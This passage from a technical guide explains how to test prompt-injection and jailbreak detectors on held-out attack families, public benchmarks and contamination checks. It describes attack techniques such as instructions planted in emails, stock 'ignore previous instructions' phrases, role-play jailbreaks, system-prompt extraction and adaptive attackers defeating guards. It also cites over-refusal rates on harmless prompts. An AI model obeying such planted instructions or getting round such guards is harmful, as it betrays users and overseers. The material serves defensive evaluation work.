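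To find out which features depend on a particular dataset, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder. This tool rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at once and each ideally stands for one concept. A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight. The retention of feature j is

rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ)

where wⱼ is the feature's weight when the probe trains on everything and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight with dataset i left out. If a feature has a weight of 2.0 overall, at least 1.8 in most folds and 0.06 in one fold, its retention is 0.03. Fomin found a feature like this, which kept only 3% of its weight when he left out jayavibhav. A negative value means that the feature went from being evidence of an attack to being evidence against one, or the reverse.

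Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama and 22 on Gemma. The share depends heavily on the cut-off. On Llama, it is 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on attacks as on benign texts, so anyone who checked only that ratio would have thought they were good attack features.

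Low retention doesn't prove that a feature is superficial. A feature that detects a technique found in only one dataset will also lose its weight when that dataset is removed. Fomin doesn't claim that the 14 shortcuts cause the gap. When he deleted them, the AUC changed by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them.

He also tried seven standard remedies, six on Llama and one on Gemma. Deleting Gemma's 22 shortcuts worked best, improving the overall result on left-out datasets by 0.7 points. Training the probe against an adversary that predicts the dataset improved it by 0.4 points, but the effect on individual datasets was erratic. Balancing the attack categories made the result slightly worse, as did two ways of giving small datasets more weight. Balancing attacks against benign texts made almost no difference.

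The seventh remedy was the most harmful and the most informative. Fomin found the 16 directions in Llama's activations that best distinguish the datasets and removed them. The overall result fell by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Accuracy rose by 21.4 points on LLMail and fell by 34.4 on InjecAgent, a set of injections hidden in the output of software tools. Some of the information that identifies a dataset seems to help identify attacks too, so a developer can't simply delete it. Fomin's tuning was not exhaustive, and none of the seven remedies added new sources of training data, the obvious next thing to try.

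### A detector that hardly loses anything

Some detectors do very well on attack families they were not trained on. Nayan, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, present AdvGuard, which tries to stop users from extracting an application's system prompt. They tested its main classifier on four families: a paraphrasing attack, an attack called PLeak that searches for effective wording, an AI agent trained to extract prompts, and a program that mutates existing attacks. In each round they trained on three families and tested on the fourth, with about 1,000 attack examples and as many benign ones. The classifier caught 99.90% of the PLeak examples and every example from the other three families, for a mean of 99.98%, with no false positives.

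This could mean that AdvGuard detects something common to all prompt extraction, or that the four families are alike in the one respect it measures. The second explanation accounts for much of the result. AdvGuard links each query in a session to the most similar earlier query, so an attacker who keeps rewording a request produces a growing cluster. The classifier receives the strength and pattern of the links but none of the text. All four attacks work by producing many variations of a query, so to this classifier they may be a single family despite their different wording.

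Another of the study's experiments supports the same conclusion. With only a detector that reads queries one at a time, AdvGuard caught 69% of attacks hidden in ordinary conversations. Adding a statistical test for clusters with unusually high total similarity raised that to 100%, before the trained classifier ran. The statistical test isn't trained on any attack family, so if it can find all the attacks, detecting a family left out of training would not be hard.

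Nayan and colleagues also ran some attacks in a way that made the clusters larger than they need to be. PLeak tests its queries on a substitute model that the attacker controls. The researchers sent all the candidate queries from such searches to the defended system, but a real attacker could search in private and send only the best few. AdvGuard's classifier runs only once a cluster has 30 queries, so it would never examine that attack, and the detector that reads single queries would have to catch it.

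The zero false positives also don't extend to unfamiliar users, because the benign prompts on both sides of the split came from the same pool. When the researchers mixed the four families into WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, AdvGuard flagged 3.4% of the benign queries.

The detector is still useful because repeated rewording is a sign of an attack and is harder to disguise than a specific phrase. The result supports the claim that AdvGuard catches new ways of generating many similar queries. Testing whether it generalizes further would require an attack family that doesn't produce many similar queries, such as one that relies on a single well-made query.

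### Separating new content from new attacks

*The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies the same problem with a design that better shows whether a detector generalizes or only catches attacks similar to those it has seen. Its detector, LeakGauge, adds a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to the end of the input and measures the probability the protected model assigns to each word of that sentence. An attack makes the sentence a more likely continuation, and a small classifier turns the probabilities into a risk score.

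Every attack example in the study combines a system prompt to protect with an attack template. Zhang and colleagues set aside 30% of the system prompts and, separately, 30% of the templates. They then tested the detector on new system prompts with familiar attacks, familiar system prompts with new attacks, and new system prompts with new attacks. They ran the same tests on a variant without the added sentence, which measured the probability the model assigned to the last 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the input itself. The table averages the AUC figures for their 11 models.

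| Detector | Both familiar | New system prompts | New attacks | Both new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the added sentence | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Without it, using the end of the input | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

If the researchers had held out only the system prompts, the two detectors would have looked equally good, but they scored differently on the new attacks. The variant had evidently learned what the ends of familiar attacks look like, so its score dropped sharply when the templates changed.

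The variant also works as a control. It would have recognised the new templates if their wording had closely resembled that of the old ones, so its failure is evidence that the wording differed. This makes LeakGauge's steady score more convincing. AdvGuard's test has no such control. The closest equivalent is the statistical test for clusters, which did about as well as the full system. This suggests that the attack families in AdvGuard's test were alike.

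LeakGauge's split is still by template, not by family, so a new template may use the same trick as a familiar one. Two further experiments held out more than templates. In the first, the researchers trained on attacks that ask for the system prompt word for word and tested on attacks that ask for its meaning, such as in translation. With both parts new, the average AUC was 0.94, compared with nearly 1 when the training attacks also asked for meaning. In the second, they trained on the Raccoon benchmark and tested on another, LeakDojo. With the threshold set to give 5% false positives, LeakGauge caught 96.3% of the attacks. However, the same team made LeakDojo, so this is a weaker test than one using another team's attacks.

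The email developer can use the same design. Each email attack combines an ordinary message with a planted instruction. Holding out some messages and, separately, some types of instruction would show which of the two the guard depends on. As a simple control, the developer can also train a word-counting classifier on the same split. If it does nearly as well as the guard on a held-out family, that family's wording is too similar to that of the training families.

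### Where to draw the boundaries

The name of a dataset or method is a poor guide to what belongs together. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) analyses one public dataset of jailbreaks and builds its test set from another that it describes as distinct, although the first dataset's jailbreaks were drawn from the second. Datasets like these should count as one source unless somebody checks for overlap. Fomin, by contrast, was right to merge his two password datasets.

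It helps to record each attack's source, the program or model that generated it, its template, its technique and the request inside it, because a guard can learn to recognise any of these. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which tests jailbreak detectors on 12 attack families, found that the prompts in one family all made the same request and differed mainly in the strings of characters at the end. A detector could have learned the request and ignored the technique. The researchers therefore built a new version of that family with 850 different requests, and also tested those requests without the strings.

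**Families defined too narrowly** leave attacks very similar to the test attacks in the training data. Three of the 12 families in *Beyond AUROC* use the same persuasive rewriting method with different generators. Separating them is useful for comparing generators, but a test of whether a guard can detect a new technique should hold out all three.

Fomin's comparison of holding out single datasets with holding out whole categories shows how large the effect can be. His probe correctly classified 71.1% of openly harmful requests when he held out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, and 44.6% when he held out both. The two datasets are similar in the model's activations, so training on one had helped the probe classify the other. For jailbreaks and indirect injections, holding out the whole category lowered accuracy by a point or less. Comparing a narrow split with a broader one is a good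 check on any boundary.

**Boundaries that are too broad** change what the test measures. If the email developer leaves out every planted instruction and trains only on jailbreaks, a low score is little evidence of how the guard would handle a new variety of planted instruction. An average over a broad family, such as all harmful requests, can also hide large differences. With one dataset left out at a time, Fomin's probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench but 42.8% of HarmBench. Merging many families also leaves only a few, which makes the average over them very uncertain.

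Merging every pair of attacks that have anything in common can put unrelated attacks in the same family. If one attack shares a generator with a second, and the second shares a request with a third, all three are merged, and the chain can continue until all 200 are in one family. It is usually better to define families by technique, delete near-duplicates across them, and handle shared requests with a two-way split like LeakGauge's. Duplicates between datasets also need to be deleted. Fomin found that 10.5% of his texts had an exact copy in another dataset, all of them benign. Such copies stay in the training data when only one of the two datasets is left out.

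## Using public jailbreak and injection benchmarks as outside tests

The email developer can get outside attack families most easily by downloading public benchmarks. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* used public datasets instead of generated prompts, partly to keep the researchers' own assumptions about how people phrase attacks out of the test. A public benchmark also contains assumptions, but they come from people other than the developer. If the team that built it believed that injections usually begin with "ignore previous instructions", most of its attacks will begin that way. Two or three benchmarks by unrelated teams are therefore more useful than one large one.

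### Requests, finished attacks and attack programs

A benchmark can supply harmful requests, finished attack prompts or programs that generate attack prompts. A harmful request states plainly what the attacker wants. An attack prompt presents that request in a form meant to get past the model's defences. The programs turn requests into attack prompts, often by trying many versions on a target model.

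*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) supplies 510 harmful requests and uses them to compare 18 methods of generating attacks. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) keeps 100 harmful requests in one dataset and finished attacks in a separate store. In one record in the store, the request is for a phishing email that steals login details, and the finished attack opens with a statement that security research is essential for protecting users.

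A new attack family needs a new technique, not just new harmful requests. If a guard has trained on jailbreaks that all use one role-play script, putting 100 new requests into that script tests it on new topics. To test it on a new technique, an evaluator could put familiar requests into an unfamiliar cipher.

*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) shows how much the attack technique affects success rates. HarmBench's requests got harmful answers 18.4% of the time, averaged over ten language models. Adding well-known "Do Anything Now" role-play scripts before the requests raised the rate to 27.4%. Attack programs also generated prompts from the same pool of requests, and the most successful of these got harmful answers 81.8% of the time. These figures measure how models respond, not what guards detect, but they show how little a test on bare requests covers.

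Lists of harmful requests are even less useful for the email guard, because its attackers mostly want ordinary actions such as forwarding a message.

### Six public benchmarks

HarmBench and JailbreakBench mainly cover harmful content, as does WildJailbreak, a much larger dataset from *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024). BIPIA covers planted instructions and comes from *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023). *InjecAgent* (2024) and *AgentDojo* (2024) test agents, which are language models that can use software tools.

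| Benchmark | First published | Contents | Guards it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | December 2023 | 250 malicious instructions, planted in emails, news articles, tables and code | Guards that check documents before the model reads them |
| HarmBench | February 2024 | 510 harmful requests, of which 400 are text and 110 include an image | Guards against harmful content, or against jailbreaks if the developer also runs the attack programs |
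| InjecAgent | March 2024 | Indirect injections against agents that use tools | Guards that check the output of tools |
| JailbreakBench | April 2024 | 100 harmful requests, 100 benign ones on the same topics, and a store of finished jailbreaks | Guards against jailbreaks |
| WildJailbreak | June 2024 | About 262,000 training examples, both plain requests and jailbreaks, with harmless lookalikes of each | Guards against jailbreaks, mainly for training and tuning |
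| AgentDojo | June 2024 | 97 tasks and 629 security tests in simulated office, banking, travel and messaging software | Guards inside a working agent |

HarmBench, WildJailbreak and BIPIA each reserve part of their data for testing, but they hold out different things.

HarmBench sets aside 410 requests for testing and leaves 100 for tuning. Mazeika and colleagues forbid tuning on the test requests or on any with the same meaning, which is stricter than removing exact copies. However, the rule doesn't cover attack techniques, so a guard can train on one attack program's output for the 100 tuning requests and then be tested on the same program's output for the other 410.

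WildJailbreak reserves 2,000 harmful jailbreaks and 250 harmless lookalikes for testing, and describes them as in-domain. Training a language model on a sample of the dataset together with general instructions cut the success rate of the reserved jailbreaks to 1.7%, compared with 71.0% for a model trained only on the general instructions. For "Do Anything Now" jailbreaks from another source, the rate fell from 66.0% to 14.0%. The training clearly carried over to the outside attacks, but they still succeeded about eight times as often as the reserved ones.

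The techniques in WildJailbreak come from real users, whose chat logs contained about 5,700 distinct tactics. Language models then combined two to seven tactics in each attack, so the wording is mostly machine-written. The tactics came only from conversations in which OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged the prompt or the response, so the collection misses jailbreaks subtle enough to avoid a flag on both.

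**BIPIA** reserves half of its attack types for testing, which is close to holding out families. It has 86,250 test prompts, but they are much less varied than you might expect from a set that size. The email part has 11,250 prompts, made by combining 50 emails, 75 malicious instructions and three positions in the email. The 75 instructions belong to only 15 attack types, so a guard that can't detect one type will miss 750 prompts.

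Many of BIPIA's attacks fail even without a guard. GPT-4, the most vulnerable of the 25 models that Yi and colleagues tested, obeyed the planted instruction in 31% of all cases and 15% of the email cases. A developer who wants to know how many attacks do damage can follow *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025), which ran its detector first, gave the model only the texts that passed, and divided the number of successful attacks by the number of all attacks.

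AgentDojo is an environment in which an agent carries out tasks, rather than a list of texts. An agent might have to summarise unread emails and forward the summary to a team leader, while one of the emails contains a planted instruction to send calendar entries to an outside server. A program then checks what the agent did. A developer can save the planted instructions and run a guard on them, or install the guard in the agent and count the attacks that still succeed.

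AgentDojo has grown since its release. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) counts more than 900 combinations of user tasks and injections, up from the original 629. Researchers still use AgentDojo, and *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on its four sets of tasks. JailbreakBench's collection of attacks can also change because it accepts new submissions.

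### Turning a benchmark into a held-out set

Each of these benchmarks needs adapting before it can serve as a held-out set for a particular guard. The email developer could adapt one in seven steps, illustrated here mostly with BIPIA.

1. Compare the benchmark with the threat model and keep only the attacks that the guard is supposed to stop. BIPIA's email attacks fit, but its attacks on programming assistants don't. The developer has to decide this before running the guard. Some cases are difficult. Geng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *PIArena*, point out that an injection can amount to disinformation when the attacker's goal matches the user's task. If the user asks which account to pay and a fraudulent email gives the wrong number, there may be no suspicious instruction for a guard to find.

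2. Assign each attack to a family. Benchmarks often sort attacks by the harm they cause. HarmBench's seven subject categories include cybercrime and misinformation, for example, and these aren't families in the sense of shared techniques. JailbreakBench records the method behind each finished attack, so a script can do most of the sorting without the developer reading anything.

3. Remove duplicates within the benchmark, between benchmarks, and between the benchmark and the guard's training data. The 11,250 email prompts in BIPIA's test half repeat the same 75 instructions. The developer could use each instruction once, in one email and one position. With the instructions from both halves of BIPIA, that gives 150 attacks.

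4. Put every attack into the format that the guard receives in use. For the email guard, this means a sender, a subject line, a message body and perhaps a quoted thread. The position of the planted instruction matters as well. Yi and colleagues found that models obeyed instructions most often at the end of a document, so a test that leaves out the ends of long emails would miss an important case.

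5. Add benign inputs that resemble the attacks, in the same format. BIPIA makes this easy, because the developer can use the same emails without the planted instructions. A guard that reacts to the topic or layout of an email will then flag both versions. For plain requests, JailbreakBench pairs a business plan for a fake charity with a description of businesses that illegally used charitable donations. *WildTeaming at Scale* shows what can go wrong without such examples in training. A language model that trained on only the harmful half of WildJailbreak refused 54.4% of the reserved harmless lookalikes, compared with 1.6% for a model that trained on all four kinds of data.

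6. Assign whole sources to development or to testing. The detector in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection*, for example, trained on Wikipedia text and a set of ordinary instructions, neither of which overlaps with BIPIA. If the developer instead trains on BIPIA's training half and tests on the other half, the attack types are new but their authors are not. Related benchmarks belong on the same side. Of JailbreakBench's 100 harmful requests, 18 come from AdvBench, an older list of harmful requests, and 27 from HarmBench or an earlier competition. HarmBench modelled its standard requests on AdvBench and the same competition.

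7. Record the version of the benchmark, the date of the download, the conversion script and a hash of the finished file. Otherwise, a later score on a larger edition of AgentDojo could look like a change in the guard.

The developer has 150 attacks and 100 clean emails, far fewer than BIPIA's published total. This loses very little information, because most of the other prompts only put the same instructions in a different email or position.

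### Training on some public sets and testing on others

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* took this approach with several kinds of detector. The researchers combined AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Deepset's injection dataset, then split the result into 694 training examples, 149 for validation and 149 for an ordinary test. They repeated this with three random splits. They chose each detector's threshold on the validation data and kept it for the ordinary test and three outside tests:

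- 384 harmful prompts from HarmBench and 384 ordinary instructions from a dataset called Alpaca.
- 339 injections from a dataset called rlchar9 and 339 harmless prompts from NotInject, which contain words typical of attacks.
- 1,993 attacks and 1,993 benign prompts from Qualifire's injection benchmark.

The simplest detector used the frequencies of words and two-word phrases. Another used sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Two more were fine-tuned versions of the small language models RoBERTa and DeBERTa. Each cell in the table shows macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for attacks and for benign text, followed by the detection rate at a 5% false-positive rate. Both figures are averages over the three splits.

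| Detector | Ordinary test | HarmBench and Alpaca | rlchar9 and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.60; 62% | 0.50; 28% | 0.81; 54% | 0.67; 15% |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.83; 71% | 0.72; 41% | 0.61; 10% | 0.72; 24% |
| RoBERTa | 0.95; 96% | 0.75; 58% | 0.64; 35% | 0.64; 31% |
| DeBERTa | 0.93; 94% | 0.75; 52% | 0.73; 60% | 0.64; 29% |

A developer who had only the ordinary test would choose RoBERTa and reject the word-frequency method. But on the test built from rlchar9 and NotInject, the word-frequency method has the best macro-F1 of the four. The researchers attribute this to the attacks in that test, which often contain obvious phrases about overriding instructions. Those phrases are a feature of the dataset, and detecting them wouldn't help against attackers who avoid them.

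Which classifier looks better also depends on the measure. On Qualifire, the word-frequency classifier beats RoBERTa on macro-F1 but catches half as many attacks at a 5% false-positive rate. RoBERTa ranks Qualifire's attacks above its benign prompts more reliably, with an AUC of 0.84 compared with 0.74 for word frequencies, but the threshold set on the familiar data works poorly on Qualifire. The detection rates in the table avoid this problem because the researchers set the 5% threshold separately on each test set. A developer who has to set the threshold beforehand may not reach those rates.

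The researchers also added hand-written rules that looked for signs such as false system messages or attempts to cancel earlier instructions. The rules raised the embedding detector's macro-F1 on Qualifire from 0.72 to 0.73, but lowered RoBERTa's score on rlchar9 and NotInject from 0.64 to 0.61.

The small training set isn't the only cause of these results. LLM Guard's injection scanner, which the researchers did not retrain, had a macro-F1 of 0.72 on Qualifire and caught 33% of the attacks at the 5% point, more than any detector in the table. On rlchar9 and NotInject, its macro-F1 was 0.45 and it caught 0.3% of the attacks. A buyer could judge it competitive or useless, depending on which benchmark they ran.

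Some differences between detectors are too uncertain to interpret. DeBERTa's 60% on rlchar9 and NotInject has a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across the three splits, so its lead over the word-frequency detector could easily be due to chance.

The three outside tests also vary in quality. HarmBench is not fully independent of the training data, because it shares some sources with JailbreakBench, which was used in training. The researchers removed matching texts, but this would not catch a reworded request. HarmBench has 400 text requests and the test used 384 prompts, so these were probably plain requests rather than finished jailbreaks. If so, the test mostly measures whether a detector can tell harmful topics from everyday ones. In the HarmBench and NotInject tests, the attacks and benign prompts come from different datasets, so a detector may respond to differences in style.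 Qualifire is the most convincing of the three because it supplies both attacks and benign prompts. RoBERTa and DeBERTa had their lowest detection rates on it.

The email developer should report a separate score for each source and give the most weight to the score from the source closest to real email.

### Old and exposed benchmarks

Public benchmarks become less useful as attackers find new techniques and guard developers train on the old ones. JailbreakBench's early attacks targeted 2023 models such as Vicuna and Llama 2. Chao and colleagues suggest training defences on the stored attacks, which rules those attacks out as a test for any guard trained on them.

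*Jailbreak Distillation* describes JBDistill, a method for building a benchmark that researchers can easily rebuild with newer models or attack programs. It starts with HarmBench's 200 standard requests and runs existing attack programs on four small open models to produce a large pool of finished attacks. It then selects 500 of them, favouring those that worked on the most models.

Much of the benchmark's success rate comes from how its prompts were selected. Random prompts from the pool of single-message attacks succeeded 53.1% of the time on the ten test models, none of which was used to build the benchmark. Choosing the prompts that had worked on the most development models raised this to 81.8%, but those prompts covered only 77.5% of the original requests. Another version took the best prompt for each request first, then filled the remaining places with the most successful prompts left.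 It covered every request and succeeded 80.3% of the time.

JBDistill solves only part of the problem for guards. Running the same attack programs again produces new prompts from the same attack families. To get a new family, the developer has to add a program that works differently, ideally one published after the guard was finished. JBDistill also selects prompts that jailbreak models, and these aren't necessarily the hardest for a guard to detect. For example, a long, elaborate role-play may be very good at jailbreaking a model but easy for a guard to recognise.

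The other answer is to keep the benchmark private, as the BELLS team does with most of its prompts. Outsiders then can't check the labels or look for duplicates, so they have to trust the benchmark's owner. The prompts are also hard to keep secret when the guard is an online service, because every test sends them to the company that runs it. The owner could ask the company not to store the prompts, or could retire them after a few uses.

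A lone developer can combine the two approaches by collecting recent attacks after the guard is finished, converting them with the same script, and keeping the resulting file private. This set will be smaller than a public benchmark, but no earlier version of the guard can have trained on the file.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A list of attacks does not change in response to the guard, even if the list is new and private. Geng and colleagues compared eight earlier injection benchmarks, including BIPIA, InjecAgent and AgentDojo, and classified the attacks in all eight as static. A good score on such a benchmark is evidence that the guard also recognises known attacks from other sources, but not that it can resist an adaptive attacker, who studies its responses and changes the attack accordingly.

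Chao and colleagues make the same point about jailbreaks. When an attack developed against an undefended model is tried on a defended one, its success rate is only a lower bound on what the best attacker could achieve. JailbreakBench therefore doesn't prescribe how to carry out attacks, since a good attack on one defence may look very different from a good attack on another.

Persistence alone greatly improves an attacker's chances. Suppose a guard catches 90% of a fixed list of attacks, and an attacker sends 20 different attacks that each have a 10% chance of getting through. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. In practice, attacks by one person tend to fail together, which lowers the figure, but an attacker who learns from each failure can raise it again.

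*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences and found that most failed once attackers adapted. The email developer can use a converted benchmark to compare versions of the guard and find attack families it misses, but needs people or programs that can attack the running guard to measure its resistance to a determined attacker.

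## Checking whether the guard has already seen the test

Even if the email developer keeps a downloaded benchmark out of the guard's training data, the benchmark may not be a held-out test. If the guard is a product, its maker may have trained it on the benchmark. If the developer fine-tuned an open model, the company that released the model may have already trained it on the benchmark. Outsiders can rarely read all the training data to check.

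### Fifteen guards on three benchmarks

In November 2025, Mozilla.ai compared nine open guards on the email and table tasks in BIPIA, the benchmark of planted instructions. It concluded that a guard called PIGuard detects indirect injections effectively. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) searched PIGuard's published training data and found 1,116 BIPIA inputs.

Liu tested fifteen guards, along with two general LLMs prompted to act as judges, on BIPIA and two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. τ-bench simulates customer-service agents for a retailer and an airline and contains no attacks of its own. For both agent benchmarks, Liu ran the tool calls that solve each task, without any language model, and saved the tools' outputs as benign examples. Liu then planted attacks, ran the same calls again and labelled an output as injected if it differed from the clean version. The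 AgentDojo attacks were the benchmark's own. For τ-bench, Liu put attacks from InjecAgent in product names, which a seller on a marketplace could write.

The table shows how many injections some of the guards caught when the threshold was set so that they flagged 1% of the benign inputs in the same test.

| Guard | AgentDojo | τ-bench | BIPIA | What is known about its training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
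| PIGuard | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% | Published; includes BIPIA inputs |
| Horizon-Labs | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% | Public sources; no overlap found |
| Wolf Defender | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% | Not public |
| Prismor | 72.2% | 15.2% | 4.0% | Two datasets of injection prompts |
| Sheltron | 20.1% | 95.2% | 57.2% | Includes agent-style inputs, according to its maker |
| Llama-3.1-8B as a judge | 55.3% | 78.3% | 8.3% | Ends in December 2023 |

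A guard's rank on one benchmark was a poor guide to its rank on another. Kendall's rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of guards, 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on, and −1 if one reverses the other. It was 0.01 between BIPIA and AgentDojo, so the two rankings agreed on only about half of the 105 pairs. It was 0.28 between the two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, and 0.31 between BIPIA and τ-bench. With only fifteen guards, none of these figures is statistically distinguishable from zero. False alarms were more consistent, as the guards that flagged the most benign outputs on AgentDojo also tended to do so on τ-bench, with a correlation of 0.67.

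Training data is only one possible reason for such differences. All of AgentDojo's injections try to make the agent take an action, while some of BIPIA's ask for a harmless task unrelated to the user's request. PIGuard caught 93% of these unrelated requests, and no other method caught more than 39%. The makers of the other guards may not have treated such requests as attacks.

PIGuard's 2.1% is low because the guard gives high scores to some benign outputs as well as to AgentDojo's attacks. At its default threshold, it caught 73.1% of the attacks but also flagged 20.0% of the benign outputs in the same test. One output that said only that a password had been updated got the maximum score of 1.00. A threshold high enough to let through nearly all the benign outputs also lets through nearly all the attacks.

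A large gap between benchmarks is therefore a reason to investigate the training data. Five checks can help, and it makes sense to start with the easiest.

### Training-data statements and release dates

The first check is to read any paper on the guard and its model card, the page where its maker documents it. Of the fifteen guards, only PIGuard and Horizon-Labs have enough public information for an outsider to audit. Wolf Defender's card reports results on a test built from AgentDojo's attacks, but the guard's training data is private, so a buyer can't tell whether its 73.8% on AgentDojo is a held-out result.

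A maker's statement about training data can also be accurate without revealing contamination. The maker may name a large collection without mentioning that it includes a benchmark, or describe the fine-tuning data but leave out the base model's. The maker is also unlikely to mention building several versions and releasing the one with the best benchmark score. Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev (2024), in *ConStat*, argue that this selection should count as contamination too, since it can inflate the score even when the training data contains no test items. They define contamination by its effect, as benchmark performance that doesn't generalize.

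The second check is to compare the end date of the guard's training data with the benchmark's release date, since a guard can't have trained on a benchmark that did not exist yet. Llama-3.1-8B, one of Liu's judges, caught 55.3% of AgentDojo's injections. Its training data ends six months before AgentDojo's release, so it can't have memorized the injections.

Dates can show that an older guard did not train on a benchmark, but not whether a newer one did. Even an older guard may have seen some of the attacks, because they can predate the benchmark. People were telling chatbots to ignore their previous instructions long before AgentDojo contained that phrase, and a collection released this year may consist of jailbreaks from 2023. An online guard can change while its name stays the same, so the developer needs the date of the version under test. A base model's published cutoff may cover only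 the main training run, not later fine-tuning on newer text.

### Searching the training data

If the training data is available, the third check is to search it for exact copies of the test material. Liu removed differences in spacing and capitalisation, then searched PIGuard's training data for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of every clean email, table or code sample. BIPIA makes its prompts by combining these parts, so a search for whole prompts would miss an attack that appears in the training data with a different email.

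Liu found 65 of the 75 text attacks from BIPIA's training half and 6 of the 50 code attacks. None of the test-half attacks appeared, but 31% of BIPIA's clean emails did, and a search for attacks alone would have missed them. A guard that has learned to pass particular emails may raise fewer false alarms on a test that reuses them.

An exact-text search can miss text whose formatting has changed. Liu first labelled AgentDojo's outputs by searching for the exact text of the planted attacks. This labelled every output containing one common attack as benign, because AgentDojo had broken the attack's lines in different places. A developer who searches training data for benchmark text can miss matches for the same reason. Exact search also misses paraphrases, translations and new attacks from the same template, so Liu treats the overlap counts as lower bounds.

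The fourth check is to search for near-duplicates, usually with embeddings. For each test example, a program finds the training example whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to it. Cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

*StepGuard* (2026), which presents a guard for the individual actions of AI agents, includes a search of this kind, comparing its training data with five benchmarks. At least 99.7% of the users' instructions in the test data had no training example with a similarity of 0.90 or more. In the first of two training sets, the average similarity between a training example and its nearest neighbour in the set was 0.78. The average similarity between a test instruction and its nearest training example was lower, between 0.64 and 0.74, so the test instructions were less like the training data than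 the training examples were like each other.

The descriptions of the agents' tools overlapped more. On one benchmark, about 15% of test examples had a tool description with a similarity above 0.90 to one in the training data. This could be a leak, or two email tools, for example, could naturally have similar descriptions. Similarity scores can't distinguish these explanations, so the team trained two versions of the guard, one on all 3,000 examples from the first training stage and one on the 2,814 that remained after removing those with closely matching tools. The first had an average F1 score of 80.9 and the second 81.1.

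This is good evidence against a large effect from the shared tools. It can't rule out a small one, because scores on individual benchmarks moved by up to about four points in either direction and the team trained each version only once. The experiment also left out the final guard's second stage of training. This kind of test requires retraining the guard, so the email developer could run it on a home-made classifier but not on a product.

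Filters based on similarity also miss some duplicates. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) reports many semantic duplicates, which are test items restated in other words, in the training data of the language model Olmo 3, even though its developers had tried hard to remove them. The study recommends replacing similarity thresholds with a small model trained to judge whether two items are duplicates. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026) presents a search tool that matches similar words as well as exact ones, and lists 36 suspected cases of contamination that only this looser search flagged. The researchers checked each case by hand. Anyone using a loose search has to do this, because two texts about the same subject may share phrases without one giving away the other.

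### Comparing seen attacks with unseen ones

The fifth check estimates how much overlap raised the guard's score, which finding overlap alone doesn't show. It compares the guard's results on attacks it trained on with its results on attacks in the same format that it didn't train on. Liu made this comparison twice for PIGuard, and the results are easy to misread.

The first used the BIPIA benchmark. PIGuard caught 97.9% of attacks when the test included both halves of the benchmark and 95.1% when it included only the half PIGuard had not trained on. Because the first figure includes some unseen attacks, the true gap between seen and unseen attacks may be more than 2.8 points. It can't exceed 4.9 points, which would be the gap if PIGuard caught every seen attack.

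PIGuard clearly did more than memorize individual attacks, but contamination may still have raised its score. The same people wrote the seen and unseen halves of the attacks, and the benchmark inserts both into the same kinds of emails, tables and code. Some of the clean emails in the test may also have been in PIGuard's training data. The 95.1% is a fair measure of how PIGuard handles new attacks made the BIPIA way, but its result on AgentDojo shows that this score can be a poor guide to how it handles other attacks.

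*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* describes the same pattern in language models that answer questions. Fine-tuning on semantic duplicates of a benchmark's items also raised accuracy on held-out items from that benchmark. In controlled experiments, accuracy on MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, rose by up to 22 points while accuracy on a control benchmark stayed flat. The common remedy of deleting contaminated items and scoring the rest would leave much of that advantage in place.

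For the second comparison, Liu used the 62 attacks from InjecAgent. PIGuard's training data includes 53 of them, but only in short prompts that pair the attack with a generic task. In τ-bench, the same attacks appear inside product names in structured data. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing attacks from its training data and 55.8% of those containing the other nine. Training on an attack's text evidently gave PIGuard no large advantage once the surrounding format changed.

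A small advantage is still possible, because only nine attacks were unseen. If Liu's 584 injected outputs were spread evenly over the 62 attacks, about 85 contained an unseen one. Even if those 85 were independent, the margin of error on the difference would be about 11 points either way, and reusing the same nine attacks makes it wider. The nine may also be easier to detect than the other 53 for reasons unrelated to training.

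Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters more than whether the guard has seen the attack strings. The Horizon-Labs guard was trained on instructions planted in documents and tool responses, and it had the best detection on both agent benchmarks, which supports this conclusion. Liu searched the five relevant sources of its training data and found no attacks from any of the benchmarks. But this is only one guard, and it differs from PIGuard in size and base model as well as training data. Training the same model on the same attacks in two formats would test Liu's conclusion more directly.

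### When new prompts are harder

Most guards don't come with searchable training data, so evaluators often write new prompts and see whether the score drops. Young tested ten guards this way. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91.0% on public prompts to 33.8% on 145 new ones, and Young suggested that contamination might explain such drops.

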